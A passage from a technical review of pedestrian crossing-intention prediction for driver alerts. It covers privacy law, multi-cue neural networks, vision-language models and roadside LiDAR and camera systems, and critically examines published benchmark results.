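The GDPR gives special protection to data about racial or ethnic origin, but not to data about age or sex. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, discusses a similar case in its 2020 guidelines on video devices, in which a shop uses cameras to estimate customers' age and sex to choose advertisements. The special rules do not apply as long as the system does not create a biometric template that could identify a particular person, but the GDPR's ordinary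 rules still apply.

With narrow exceptions, the EU's AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, but the ban does not cover age or sex.

A carmaker could therefore probably estimate pedestrians' ages lawfully, particularly if the system does the calculation in the car and keeps neither the image nor the estimate. Privacy advocates can object that pedestrians, unlike drivers, have no practical way to refuse, and that a function added for safety could later be used for something else. Carmakers can reply that a detector has to process the same images anyway, and that an age estimate that is deleted after a second adds little intrusion.

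The requirement to process only necessary data is harder to meet. A company that wants to infer sex would have to show that doing so improves the warning, and the results on PIE and JAAD provide little evidence that it does. To justify inferring age, it would need evidence on children and older people that the studies by Dong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues do not provide.

Training and testing raise a separate problem because they require stored video and labels. Checking a detector for unequal errors by skin tone may require recording information that reveals racial or ethnic origin, which the GDPR generally prohibits unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Developers can film paid volunteers who agree to the labelling, but staged recordings contain fewer of the unexpected events that make real streets dangerous.

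## Networks that combine several cues

A pedestrian's track, pose or head direction alone is often not enough to predict whether they will cross, so most recent predictors combine these cues and add information about the street and the car. These networks score highest on the public benchmarks. However, much of their accuracy on the PIE benchmark comes from the car's speed, which is of little use when the driver has not noticed the pedestrian.

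### How weak cues add up

Suppose that 10% of the pedestrians on a street cross in front of the car, so the odds of crossing are 1 to 9. Each cue multiplies these odds by its frequency among people who cross divided by its frequency among people who do not. In Vinkestijn and You's counts for PIE, four seconds before the event, this ratio is 2.0 for a head turned to the road and 1.3 for movement towards the road. Someone with both cues has a 22% probability of crossing. If people who cross were also three times as likely to be near a crosswalk (an invented figure), being near one would raise the probability to 45%.

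Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the cues are independent. People near a crosswalk probably turn their heads more often, and multiplying then counts some evidence twice. A network trained on all the cues together can learn how much they overlap. It can also learn that the meaning of a cue depends on the place. For example, someone looking up the road at a bus stop is probably waiting for the bus.

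### What the street adds

The simplest way to include the street is to give the network a crop wider than the bounding box, or the whole frame. A more abstract option is a segmentation map, in which a separate network labels every pixel as road, pavement, vehicle, person and so on. A graph is even more compact because it contains only a few objects and the distances between them.

Adding street width, signs and crosswalks improved the early JAAD classifier that relied on walking and looking, but later evidence that such context helps is weaker. When Kotseruba and colleagues examined the errors of their 2021 baselines, they found that people who crossed away from intersections were somewhat harder to predict in JAAD, but a traffic light or zebra crossing at the intersection made no difference in PIE. This may be because a light that lets pedestrians cross also stops the car, so the car's speed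 already provides much of the same information.

The street scene can also cause a network to predict wrongly, as in two errors shown in *TrajFusionNet*. In a PIE clip, the network predicted that a pedestrian standing almost still near a zebra crossing, but not directly in front of it, would not cross. When the car stopped for other people, this pedestrian quickly stepped out beside the crossing. In a JAAD clip, the car was turning at an intersection, so someone walking along the roadside moved across the image like a person crossing, and the network predicted a crossing.

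Pedestrians often cross in groups, so the people around a pedestrian can help predict whether that person will cross. *ESIA* (Wu, Dang and colleagues, 2026) predicts crossing intent for everyone in the scene at once. Its graph links people who face the same way and stand close together, and links everyone to a shared description of the surroundings. The system gives each possible set of predictions a total penalty and searches for the set with the lowest.

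In a simplified version, suppose a network that considers each person separately gives a woman a 45% probability of crossing and the man beside her 90%. Each answer has a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of its probability, which is 0.80 for "she crosses", 0.60 for "she waits" and 0.11 for "he crosses". If different answers for neighbours add a penalty of 0.5, the total is about 0.90 for "both cross" and 1.20 for "only he crosses". The system chooses the lowest total, so it predicts that both will cross.

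The people around a pedestrian can mislead a network, though. In *EfficientPIE*, Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show a scene in which their network predicted that a blind man would cross, apparently because the people near him were about to. They considered it obvious that he did not intend to cross.

Adding the car's speed improves predictions the most, but it is also the most doubtful cue because it reflects how the driver has already reacted to the pedestrian. A network's score without speed is therefore more relevant for driver alerts.

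### SF-GRU and PCPA: weighting the cues

Early combined networks differed mainly in where they joined the cues. SF-GRU (2020) stacks recurrent networks, feeds the most complex cues, such as images, into the bottom layers, and adds simpler ones higher up. Other designs process each cue separately and join the results at the end. Kotseruba and colleagues found that the arrangement made little difference, with F1 scores between 0.67 and 0.71 for five recurrent designs on PIE.

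PCPA (pedestrian crossing prediction with attention) takes four cues from 16 video frames: the bounding box (4 numbers per frame), 18 body joints (36 numbers), the car's speed (1 number) and an image crop 1.5 times the size of the box.

Each of the three numerical cues goes through its own recurrent network, which produces a state of 256 numbers after every frame. The images go through C3D, a network whose filters span consecutive frames as well as neighbouring pixels, so they respond to movement. C3D was pretrained on a large collection of sports videos.

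PCPA then weights the frames. For each cue, it compares the state after every frame with the state after the last one:

score of frame i = (last state) · W · (state i)

weight of frame i = e^(score of frame i) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all frames

The network learns the matrix W in training. It joins the weighted sum of the states with the last state to summarize that cue.

The same formula then gives each of the four summaries a weight. If the scores for boxes, pose, speed and images are 2, 0, 1 and 1, the weights are 53%, 7%, 20% and 20%. The network computes new weights for every pedestrian, so it can in principle rely less on pose when a parked car hides the legs. A last layer turns the weighted result into a probability that the pedestrian will cross.

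| PCPA version | F1 on PIE | F1 on JAADall |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Weights for frames only | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Weights for cues only | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.77 | 0.68 |

On PIE, weighting the cues accounted for the whole gain, and the surroundings added almost nothing. F1 was 0.77 with both a crop no larger than the bounding box and a wider crop, and 0.78 with the entire frame. Kotseruba and colleagues conclude that context helps, but Lorenzo and colleagues later got a spread of 0.06 just by retraining PCPA, which is larger than the 0.01 gain from using the entire frame.

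### TrajFusionNet+: adding a forecast and a graph

TrajFusionNet+, which Landry and Akhloufi published in 2026, takes only boxes, car speed and scene images. It derives everything else from these.

A transformer first uses the last half second of data to predict the pedestrian's bounding boxes and the car's speed for the next 60 frames (two seconds) in a single pass. Training it requires no crossing labels, because its predictions can be compared with the rest of each recorded track. Landry and Akhloufi could therefore train it on 49,527 sequences from PIE, compared with 4,770 for the parts that predict crossings.

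The software then draws the observed and forecast boxes as rectangles on four frames from the observation window. It draws only in the green and blue channels, so the red channel preserves the pedestrian's appearance. An image network turns each frame into 512 numbers, and a small transformer combines the four results. The rectangles mark the pedestrian and show where the forecast path lies relative to the kerb, the cars and any crosswalk.

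A segmentation network labels the same four frames to build the graph. From each labelled frame, the software extracts eight points:

- the pedestrian in question
- the two largest other pedestrians
- the centre of the road, and the road point nearest the pedestrian
- the nearest point of the pavement
- the two largest vehicles

A link from the pedestrian to each of the other seven points stores the distance and angle between them in the image. Each point and each link has two numbers, so the graph has 30 numbers per frame. The graph doesn't include crosswalks or traffic lights, so only the image part can detect them.

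A second transformer takes the observed boxes and speeds, the graph data and the two-second forecast as one sequence. A few final layers combine its output with that of the image part to predict whether the pedestrian will cross.

### Results from 2021 to 2026

All the networks in the table predict one to two seconds before the event. The single-image baseline uses only the last frame of the observation window, and the others use the whole window. Pedestrian Graph+ uses a graph of body joints, and *GTransPDM* (2024) combines such a graph with the pedestrian's position and the car's motion. ADAPT, the network in *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction*, uses depth and segmentation maps as well as images, pose, bounding boxes and speed.

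| Network | Year | PIE AUC | PIE F1 | JAADall AUC | JAADall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-image baseline (VGG16) | 2021 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| SF-GRU | 2020 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| PCPA | 2021 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Pedestrian Graph+ | 2022 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| PedFormer | 2023 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| GTransPDM | 2024 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
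| TrajFusionNet | 2025 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| ADAPT | 2026 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| TrajFusionNet+ | 2026 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.73 |

The best F1 on PIE has risen by 0.10 since PCPA but has hardly moved since 2023. TrEP, which uses only bounding boxes and the car's speed, also reaches 0.87, so the images and graphs in newer networks have not raised the best score.

How much newer networks improve on PCPA on JAADall depends on which PCPA score is used. Kotseruba and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.68 for PCPA, their own network, but Landry and Akhloufi list it at 0.57 and the ADAPT paper lists it at 0.52. Each new network's gain over PCPA looks about three times as large when measured against these lower scores. A 2022 network by Bai and colleagues has an F1 of 0.77 in one of the latter two papers and 0.64 in the other. Because scores for the same network vary this much between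 papers, differences of a few hundredths cannot show which network is best.

JAADall also inflates networks' scores because its many distant bystanders are easy to classify as not crossing. A warning system has to predict who will cross among people close to the road, as in JAADbeh. On JAADbeh, PCPA was at chance with an AUC of 0.50, and ADAPT reaches 0.70. Kotseruba and colleagues found that adding the bystanders harmed some predictions. The three models they compared all failed on the same 3% of crossing samples in JAADbeh and the same 10% in JAADall.

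### Which cue earned the gain

An ablation removes one part of a network and measures how much the score drops. Landry and Akhloufi did this for TrajFusionNet+:

| Removed | F1 on PIE | F1 on JAADall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Car's speed | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Forecast in the sequence part | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Boxes drawn on the images | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Graph of road elements | 0.86 | 0.72 |

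The car's speed matters most on PIE. Without it, recall fell from 0.88 to 0.76, so the network missed twice as many crossings. The lower recall is closer to what to expect when the driver has not reacted, because the speed input can reflect braking the driver has already begun. Even 0.76 may be optimistic, because slowing also changes how the pedestrian's bounding box grows in the image.

The drawn boxes matter most on JAADall, but part of their benefit may be that they point out the right person. An ablation in the 2025 version separates the effects better. With one image and only the observed boxes drawn, F1 on JAADall was 0.64. Drawing the forecast boxes as well raised it by 0.03 to 0.67, and adding a second image raised it by another 0.05 to 0.72.

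The graph, the main addition in the 2026 version, raised the score by 0.01 on each dataset. Only repeated training runs could show whether a gain this small is more than chance.

### One frame instead of sixteen

EfficientPIE takes a single image, a 300-by-300-pixel crop around the pedestrian. Qu and colleagues first compared one image with several on PIE and got an accuracy of 0.873 with one and 0.871 with several. The choice of frame from the half-second window hardly mattered, since the scene changes little in that time.

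The network saves computation by splitting each convolution, the operation that slides small filters over an image, into two cheaper steps. It filters every channel separately and then mixes the channels at each pixel. Compared with an ordinary convolution, the cost is

1 ÷ (number of output channels) + 1 ÷ (filter width)²

For 256 channels and filters three pixels wide, that is 0.115, or about a ninth.

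Training starts with the first frame of every clip and adds the others one at a time, with a rule that limits how much the network forgets about earlier frames. This raised accuracy on PIE from 0.87 to 0.91. Adding random noise to the network's outputs during training raised it to 0.92.

Qu and colleagues also report an F1 of 0.95 on PIE, which cannot come from the usual test samples. F1 equals 2 × TP ÷ (2 × TP + errors), where TP is the number of correct "will cross" predictions. If errors make up 8% of the samples, an F1 of 0.95 requires TP to be 76% of them, but only about 25% of PIE samples in the benchmark are crossers. The calculation may have treated "will not cross" as the positive answer or used PIE's intention labels, which mark 77% of the people as wanting to cross. In either case, the PIE scores do not belong in the ranking above.

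The results on JAAD look more comparable, with the same AUC as TrajFusionNet+ (0.86) and a lower F1 (0.62 against 0.73). Even this comparison is rough, because Qu and colleagues cut their clips differently from the benchmark. Under the benchmark's conditions, the 2021 single-image baseline had an AUC of only 0.60 on PIE. Better training probably explains part of the difference, and different samples or labels probably explain the rest.

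A network that uses a single frame can make a prediction as soon as a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, without waiting to collect a sequence of frames. But one image cannot show whether a person walking towards the kerb is slowing down.

### Computing time

The table gives the time per prediction, first for the network alone and then with the pose or segmentation networks that supply its inputs. EfficientPIE ran on an NVIDIA RTX 3090 and the others on an RTX 3060, both desktop graphics cards. EfficientPIE's accuracies come from its own test samples. A system that always answered "will not cross" would have an accuracy of about 0.75 on the benchmark's PIE samples and about 0.8 on JAADall.

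| Network | Alone | With inputs | Accuracy, PIE | Accuracy, JAADall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientPIE | 0.21 ms | 0.21 ms | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| TrajFusionNet-Small | 4.6 ms | 4.6 ms | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| TrajFusionNet | 12 ms | 12 ms | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| PCPA | 16 ms | 239 ms | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Pedestrian Graph+ | 2.7 ms | 240 ms | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| TrajFusionNet+ | 33 ms | 197 ms | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| TrajFusionNet+, lighter segmentation | 33 ms | 88 ms | 0.92 | 0.89 |

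The times that include computing the inputs overstate the delay in a moving car. PCPA's 239 ms matches 15.5 ms for the network plus 14 ms of pose estimation for each of the 16 frames. *TrajFusionNet* reports 48 ms for the same network, which matches one run of the network plus a single, slower pose estimate. The car's software can store the joints from earlier frames and estimate only those in the newest frame, so each new prediction would take about 30 ms. Similarly, TrajFusionNet+ needs one new segmentation map per frame instead of four, so each prediction would take about 74 ms.

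Very short reported times can understate how long a network takes in use. Qu and colleagues' figure of 0.21 ms comes from runs of 128 samples. If the graphics card processed all 128 together, 0.21 ms is each sample's share of a 27 ms run, and a single pedestrian could take longer. *GTransPDM* reports 0.05 ms on a single graphics card, a time that cannot include the pose estimation the network depends on.

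The times in the table are for one pedestrian and exclude detection and tracking. TrajFusionNet+ draws different boxes for each person, so its network has to run again for everyone near the road. Processing ten people one after another would take more than the 0.3 s allowed for the whole system, although a graphics card can process several at once.

Even with stored maps, TrajFusionNet+ takes about 62 ms longer than its predecessor and improves F1 by 0.01. With that delay, a car travelling at 50 km/h that would have stopped just short of a pedestrian would instead hit them at about 12 km/h. The simpler network is probably the better choice for a driver alert.

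### More cameras and longer forecasts

*PIP-Net* (Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) combines seven cues: the pedestrian's bounding box and joints, the car's speed, an image crop, the movement of pixels inside the crop, a segmentation map and a depth map. Depth estimates from one camera are noisy, especially at the edges of objects, so PIP-Net uses the segmentation map to outline each person and vehicle and gives the area inside each outline its average depth.

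Adding this cleaned depth map to a basic version raised F1 on PIE from 0.79 to 0.83, and adding the pixel movement as well raised it to 0.84. The raw depth map alone raised it only to 0.80. Azarmi and colleagues also removed the basic cues one at a time. The box history was again the most useful cue about the pedestrian. Accuracy fell by 8.6% without it, 3.8% without the car's speed, 3.5% without the joints, 3.4% without the segmentation map and 1.7% without the crop.

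A second version uses three cameras, facing front-left, front and front-right, because a person about to cross can be outside the front camera's view when the car turns. The software joins the three images into one wide picture, removing the overlap of about 11%, and marks which camera has the pedestrian in view. Azarmi and colleagues labelled 1,481 pedestrians in recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars, and 63% of those pedestrians came from the side cameras.

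The reported accuracy is 85.4% two seconds ahead and 79.3% between two and four seconds ahead. Always answering "will not cross" would be right for 72% of the labelled pedestrians, so the advantage at the longer range is modest. There is no reported one-camera result for the same pedestrians, so the benefit of the extra cameras is unmeasured. The case for side cameras instead rests on their coverage, because a system cannot warn about someone outside its view.

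A longer observation window usually helped the three-camera version, but for predictions four seconds ahead, watching for four seconds gave lower accuracy than watching for three. The network had predicted crossings from earlier behaviour, but the people then changed their minds.

Networks that combine several cues all lose accuracy as they predict further ahead. On PIE, PIP-Net and two other networks each lost almost 7% of their AUC when the forecast lengthened from one second to two. Kotseruba and colleagues found that accuracy on PIE fell by up to 20% over the same range. A car passing half a metre from the kerb at 50 km/h needs the prediction 2.4 s before the pedestrian's first step, so the headline scores overstate how accurate its predictions would be.

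### Learning from drivers' explanations

Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion*, use as input the reasons that drivers wrote down when they labelled the PSI dataset. Their network takes four groups of features:

- attention, such as looking at the car or hesitating
- position, such as the distance to the kerb
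- the situation, such as traffic density and the speed of nearby vehicles
- products of features from the other groups, such as looking while stepping out

The network turns each of the four input groups into one list of numbers, and a small transformer compares the four lists. On the first version of the PSI dataset, the network reached an F1 of 0.90 and an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.72 and 0.75 for SF-GRU and 0.58 and 0.61 for PCPA.

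The ablation suggests that this large lead comes partly from the drivers' sentences. Removing the situation group lowered F1 to 0.75 and AUC to 0.79, while removing any other group lowered F1 by at most 0.04. The situation group includes a numerical summary of the sentences, and some attention features also come from them. A driver who wrote that a man was stepping towards the road had usually also judged that he would cross, and the network has to predict that judgement.

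A car would not have these sentences for a pedestrian it has just detected, so 0.90 is not a fair estimate of performance on the road. On the larger second version of PSI, the same design reached an F1 of 0.78 and an AUC of 0.79.

The network also computes how far each case lies from its training data. One crowded scene, which had no written explanations, had a distance of 2,330, compared with 11 for a routine crossing at a crosswalk. Excluding the most distant 20% of cases raised accuracy from 0.89 to 0.94 on the first version and from 0.71 to 0.75 on the second. A warning system can't exclude pedestrians, though, because it must either alert the driver or not.

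Explanations could still help if a network used them only during training. In a technique called distillation, a network that has only the camera's data learns to imitate one that has the text. The ADAPT paper cites work by Osman and colleagues (2024) that adds descriptions of the scene in this way.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models learn from very many images paired with text, so they can connect a scene with ideas such as "bus stop" or "school crossing" that are rare in crossing datasets. Researchers either train a small predictor on such a model's internal representation of an image or ask a general model in words whether a pedestrian will cross.

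ClipCross trains a predictor by adapting CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, to distinguish people who will cross from people who won't. Ashayer and colleagues list its accuracy on the first version of PSI as 0.83, its F1 as 0.80 and its AUC as 0.86. TrEP had the same accuracy and an F1 of 0.77, so the language-trained features brought a small gain in F1. Ashayer and colleagues' own network scored below both without its situation group.

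Two studies from 2025 asked general-purpose models whether a pedestrian would cross. Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang tested video input and different prompts, and Zambare and colleagues gave raw video to Google's Gemini 2.5 without training it for the task. Prompting needs no crossing labels, which is attractive for rare situations. But a warning system needs a probability to compare with a threshold, and a plain "yes" or "no" does not provide one.

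Vinkestijn and You's *GLANCE-LT* pairs a vision-language model with a motion predictor. Its F1 on PIE is 0.78 one second before the event, lower than TrajFusionNet+'s 0.87 at one to two seconds, although the tests differ.

Response time limits how a car could use a large model. If the model took 2 s to answer instead of the 0.3 s allowed for the system, the time needed to stop from 50 km/h would grow from 2.8 to 4.5 s, and the car would travel 28 metres before the alert. Running the model on a remote server would add radio delay and would fail where there is no signal.

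A large, slow model could still supply facts that change slowly. It could identify a bus stop, a school entrance or a broken traffic light a few seconds before the car arrives and pass this context to a small network that updates the crossing probability with every frame. The driver's alert would then not have to wait for the large model.

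## Predicting from roadside cameras and LiDAR

A sensor on a pole beside the road can often detect a child behind a parked van, whom a car's camera cannot detect however good the network that analyses its images. Researchers have therefore built crossing predictors that use fixed cameras and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. Several researchers report accuracies around 95%, mostly from small tests at a single site.

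### What a fixed, raised sensor changes

A sensor on a pole does not move, so the system does not have to subtract a car's motion from its measurements. In a moving car, even a small gyroscope error makes a standing person seem to drift. A fixed sensor mounted one degree out of alignment places a person 30 metres away about half a metre from their true position, but the misalignment is the same in every frame, so the estimated speed is still correct. Engineers can remove the error by calibrating the sensor once.

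Height is the larger advantage. A parked vehicle hides a strip of ground behind it, and a person is completely hidden within

hidden strip = distance to the vehicle's far side × (vehicle height − person's height) ÷ (sensor height − vehicle height)

The table gives the strip for a child 1.2 metres tall when the far side of the vehicle is 10 metres from the sensor.

| Sensor height | Behind a car 1.5 m tall | Behind a van 2.5 m tall |
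|---|---|---|
| 1.3 m (behind a windscreen) | Hidden at any distance | Hidden at any distance |
| 2.1 m | 5.0 m | Hidden at any distance |
| 4 m | 1.2 m | 8.7 m |
| 6 m | 0.7 m | 3.7 m |

A sensor mounted 6 metres up still can't see a child standing close behind a van, so a site with parked vans needs a second sensor on another corner. But a roadside system has usually been tracking the child before she reaches the edge of the van. An in-car system that first detects her as she steps out still has to fill its observation window before it can predict whether she will cross.

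A LiDAR mounted low can detect pedestrians better than one mounted high. *Vulnerable Road User (VRU)* (Wei, Zhang and Wu, 2025), the final report of a project funded by California's transport department, compared a LiDAR 3 to 4 metres up and tilted down by 45° with one at about 1.5 metres that pointed almost horizontally. The low sensor detected 15% more of the pedestrians and had a 20% wider effective range, because its beams struck upright bodies more evenly. But it would sit level with the roof of a parked car, which could block its view. A site where parked cars block the low sensor and the high one misses pedestrians probably needs sensors at both heights.

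Engineers can measure the kerb line around a fixed sensor in advance, and the signal controller can supply the state of the pedestrian light. A car has to recognise both from its own images while it moves.

The main drawback of roadside sensors is their limited coverage. The LiDAR systems described below track pedestrians reliably only up to about 30 metres, and a predictor trained at one crossing may not suit the next. In *Trajectory tracking and prediction of pedestrian's crossing intention using roadside LiDAR*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues cite US figures for 2013 in which 69% of fatal pedestrian crashes happened away from intersections. Sensors installed only at intersections would miss these crashes. In the same figures, 72% of the fatal crashes happened at night, which favours LiDAR because it supplies its own light.

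### From laser points to a track

Zhao and colleagues mounted a 16-beam LiDAR sensor about 2.1 metres up, on top of a pedestrian signal in Reno, Nevada. The sensor rotates ten times a second, and each rotation produces a new cloud of points, mostly from the road, buildings and trees. Software turns these clouds into pedestrian tracks in several steps.

Processing roadside LiDAR data starts with removing the background. The Reno software adds up many frames, finds which small blocks of space nearly always contain points, and deletes the points in those blocks. Al-Shimaysawee, Al-Dabbagh and Jabbar (2026), in *Infrastructure-Based LiDAR Collision Detection Using Trajectory Prediction and Geometric Intersection Analysis*, instead recorded the empty scene once and deleted every new point within 0.3 metres of a recorded one. This method is simpler, but it can delete part of a person leaning against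 a wall or a lamp post.

The software then groups the remaining points into objects. The usual method, DBSCAN, finds points with a minimum number of neighbours within a given radius and joins neighbouring points into one cluster. Al-Shimaysawee and colleagues set the minimum to five points within 1.5 metres, which would merge two people walking a metre apart into a single object. Zhao and colleagues varied both the radius and the minimum number with distance, because the points thin out as the laser beams spread.

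This thinning explains the limited range. The Reno sensor's beams are two degrees apart, so at 10 metres about five of them hit an adult and return around 70 points. At 30 metres the beams are more than a metre apart, so only one or two hit an adult and return five to ten points. Further away, there may be too few points to form a cluster. The 128-beam sensor that Wei and colleagues chose has beams 0.35 degrees apart, so about nine would hit an adult at 30 metres.

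A small neural network classifies each cluster as a pedestrian or a vehicle from the number of points, their distance from the sensor and the direction in which they spread, since a person's points mostly extend upwards and a car's mostly along the road. The software tracks each object by matching it with the nearest one in the previous frame and smoothing the result with a Kalman filter. Al-Shimaysawee and colleagues keep a lost track for five frames, or half a second. A 12-metre bus driving past at 30 km/h hides a pedestrian for about 1.4 s, so when the pedestrian reappears, the software treats them as a new object with no history.

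*High-Resolution Micro Traffic Data from Roadside LiDAR Sensors for Connected-Vehicles* (University of Nevada, Reno, 2018) reports the accuracy of these steps. The software removed over 99% of background points at a quiet site and over 97% at a busy one. Clustering and classification were each about 96% accurate, and tracking was about 95% accurate within 30 metres. If errors in the last three steps were independent, all three would be correct for about 88% of road users. The true share is probably higher, because the same distant or hidden people cause errors at every step.

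Speed was less certain. The report found that 90% of estimates were within 2.5 mph (1.1 m/s) of the true value. An error that size hardly matters for a car, but it is most of a pedestrian's walking speed.

Rain and snow reduced the accuracy of vehicle counts only slightly. Missed and falsely detected vehicles together came to 0.14% of the true number in good weather, 1.0% in rain and 1.9% in snow, where falling flakes caused 35 false detections.

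With a track and a known kerb line, the quantities that matter for crossing follow from simple geometry. At the Reno site, the edge of the road was the line y = 5x + 80, in metres from the sensor, so a pedestrian's distance from it is

distance to kerb = |5x − y + 80| ÷ √26

A pedestrian at x = −11, y = 14 is 2.2 metres from the road. If they walk at 1.4 m/s at an angle of 60° to the shortest path, they approach the kerb at half that speed, 0.7 m/s, and reach it in 3.1 s.

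### Early LiDAR predictors

*Probabilistic Prediction of Pedestrian Crossing Intention Using Roadside LiDAR Data* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2019) presents one of the first methods for turning such tracks into crossing probabilities. The method, now mainly of historical interest, uses a modified Naive Bayes classifier that the 2018 Nevada report had already described. For each outcome, crossing or not crossing, the classifier looks up how common each of the pedestrian's position, speed and heading was among earlier pedestrians with that outcome, and multiplies the frequencies together.

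The method divides each quantity into ranges so that it can look up frequencies. The modified version tries between one and ten ranges per quantity, each with at least five training records, and keeps the highest result for each outcome, crossing and not crossing. The two results may not add up to 1, so the method rescales them. If the highest result is 0.30 for crossing and 0.20 for not crossing, the probability of crossing is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 60%.

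The Nevada researchers concluded that the quantities were independent, as the multiplication requires, because no two had a correlation above 0.12. But correlation measures only straight-line relationships. If people slow down beside the crosswalk and walk faster on either side of it, their speed depends strongly on their position, yet the correlation can be close to zero.

The researchers trained the classifier on 21 people who crossed and 29 who did not, tested it on ten of each, and predicted a crossing whenever the probability exceeded 40%.

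| Time before crossing | Crossing pedestrians identified | Non-crossing pedestrians identified |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 s | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 2.5 s | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 2.0 s | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 1.5 s | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 0.5 s | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

At 2.5 s, the classifier identified all ten pedestrians who crossed, but it also flagged three of the ten who did not. That is early enough even for a car passing half a metre from the kerb at 50 km/h. If these rates held on a street where 10% of pedestrians cross, only 27% of the alerts would be correct.

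With ten people, though, both rates are very uncertain. Three wrong answers out of ten could come from a true false-alarm rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and ten right answers out of ten could come from a true recall as low as 69%.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues used a neural network at the same intersection. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and restore it, reduced six measurements (three position coordinates, speed, heading and distance to the crosswalk) to five. A second network then classified the pedestrian. They used separate models for pavement within 2 metres of the start of the crosswalk and pavement between 2 and 5 metres away.

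| | Within 2 m of the crosswalk | 2 to 5 m away |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing samples identified | 37 of 37 | 23 of 23 |
| Non-crossing samples identified | 19 of 21 | 59 of 64 |
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy without the autoencoder | 89.7% | 88.5% |

The network's false alarms were for people who walked close to the kerb or unusually slowly. Without the autoencoder, it missed 10 of the 23 crossing samples in the outer zone.

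The labels make this result less useful for an alert than it looks. Zhao and colleagues labelled a track as crossing only if the person stepped off the pavement within the same zone. Someone who started 4 metres from the crosswalk, walked up to it and crossed was labelled as not crossing in the outer zone, so the model learned to classify that person as not crossing until the last 2 metres. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers those 2 metres in 1.4 s. That is enough warning for a car passing 3 metres from the kerb at 50 km/h, but not for one passing half a metre away. The researchers tried a third zone, up to 10 metres from the crosswalk, but only 3 of its 187 samples were crossings, too few to train a model.

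### The Munich study

Traffic lights change the prediction problem because most pedestrians follow them. In *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Intention at Signalized Intersections Using Roadside LiDAR Sensors*, Álvarez-Ossorio Martínez and Margreiter recorded a busy crossing in Munich in March 2022 with two LiDAR sensors, one for long range and one for the blind spot beneath it. They used video to label the data and logged whether the pedestrian light was red or green. They tracked 118 people and kept 78 who came within 5 metres of the crossing, half of whom crossed.

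Four kinds of classifier used eight inputs, five from earlier work on crossings without lights and three added for pedestrian behaviour at signals. Each reached an accuracy of around 90%, and the neural network and the classification tree did best. The classifiers make a separate prediction for each frame, ten times a second. To correct brief errors, the system takes the majority of the current prediction and the four before it. A changed prediction then needs three frames instead of one to take effect, which adds a delay of 0.2 s.

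The test set contained 1,545 frames but only ten people, five of whom crossed. Frames of the same person a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so they are not independent tests. If all 1,545 frames had been independent, an accuracy of 90% would have a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. If the classifier had instead been scored by person and judged nine of the ten correctly, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 56% to almost 100%. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points would take about 140 people.

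Such a small test can show that the method runs on real tracks and is probably better than guessing, which would be right half the time in this balanced sample. It cannot rank the four classifiers, since one unusual pedestrian could reverse the order. It also cannot show how well the system would work at another crossing.

The test also doesn't show how much of the accuracy comes from the pedestrian signal alone. A predictor could do well by predicting that people will cross on green and wait on red, but it would miss everyone who crosses on red while drivers have a green light. Those people most need a driver alert, so an alert system needs a separate test on them.

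### Predicting the crosswalk from cameras

Cameras can show which way a person's body and face are turned, which sparse LiDAR points cannot. At many corners, people wait in the same place for two different crosswalks. *VRU-CIPI* (Abdelrahman, Abdel-Aty and Tran, 2025) predicts which of the two a person will take, so that a system can warn the right drivers or switch the right light.

Eight cameras recorded 270 hours of video at two large intersections in Florida. The dataset contains 962 people: 573 pedestrians, 300 cyclists and others on unpowered wheels, and 89 users of e-scooters, electric wheelchairs and similar devices. Of these people, 119 were filmed at night and 101 in rain.

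Engineers mark the waiting area and the crosswalks in each camera's image. The software detects and tracks everyone. Because some cameras are far away, it enlarges a crop of the waiting area to estimate body and face direction. It averages the measurements over each half second. A recurrent network and a small transformer process the last five averages, which cover 2.5 s.

| Inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
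| Position | 92.7% |
| Position and movement | 93.0% |
| Position, movement and layout of the waiting area | 93.3% |
| All of these and pose | 96.5% |

A person's position is usually enough to predict which crosswalk they will use. Adding pose cuts the error rate from 6.7% to 3.5%. In one example, a skateboarder was nearer to one crosswalk but turned towards the other, and the network correctly predicted which one they would use.

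The system chooses which of two crosswalks a pedestrian will take and assumes that everyone in the waiting area will cross, so its 96.5% accuracy does not measure how well it predicts whether someone will cross. It would assign a crosswalk even to someone waiting there for a friend. Abdelrahman and colleagues compare their result with fixed-camera studies of whether people cross at all, which reached between 76% and 95%, but those studies answered a different question on different videos. Abdelrahman and colleagues acknowledge that the videos differ, and that a system relying on known waiting areas is harder to move to a new place than one based on a car's camera. They show example scenes for night and rain but give no separate accuracies.

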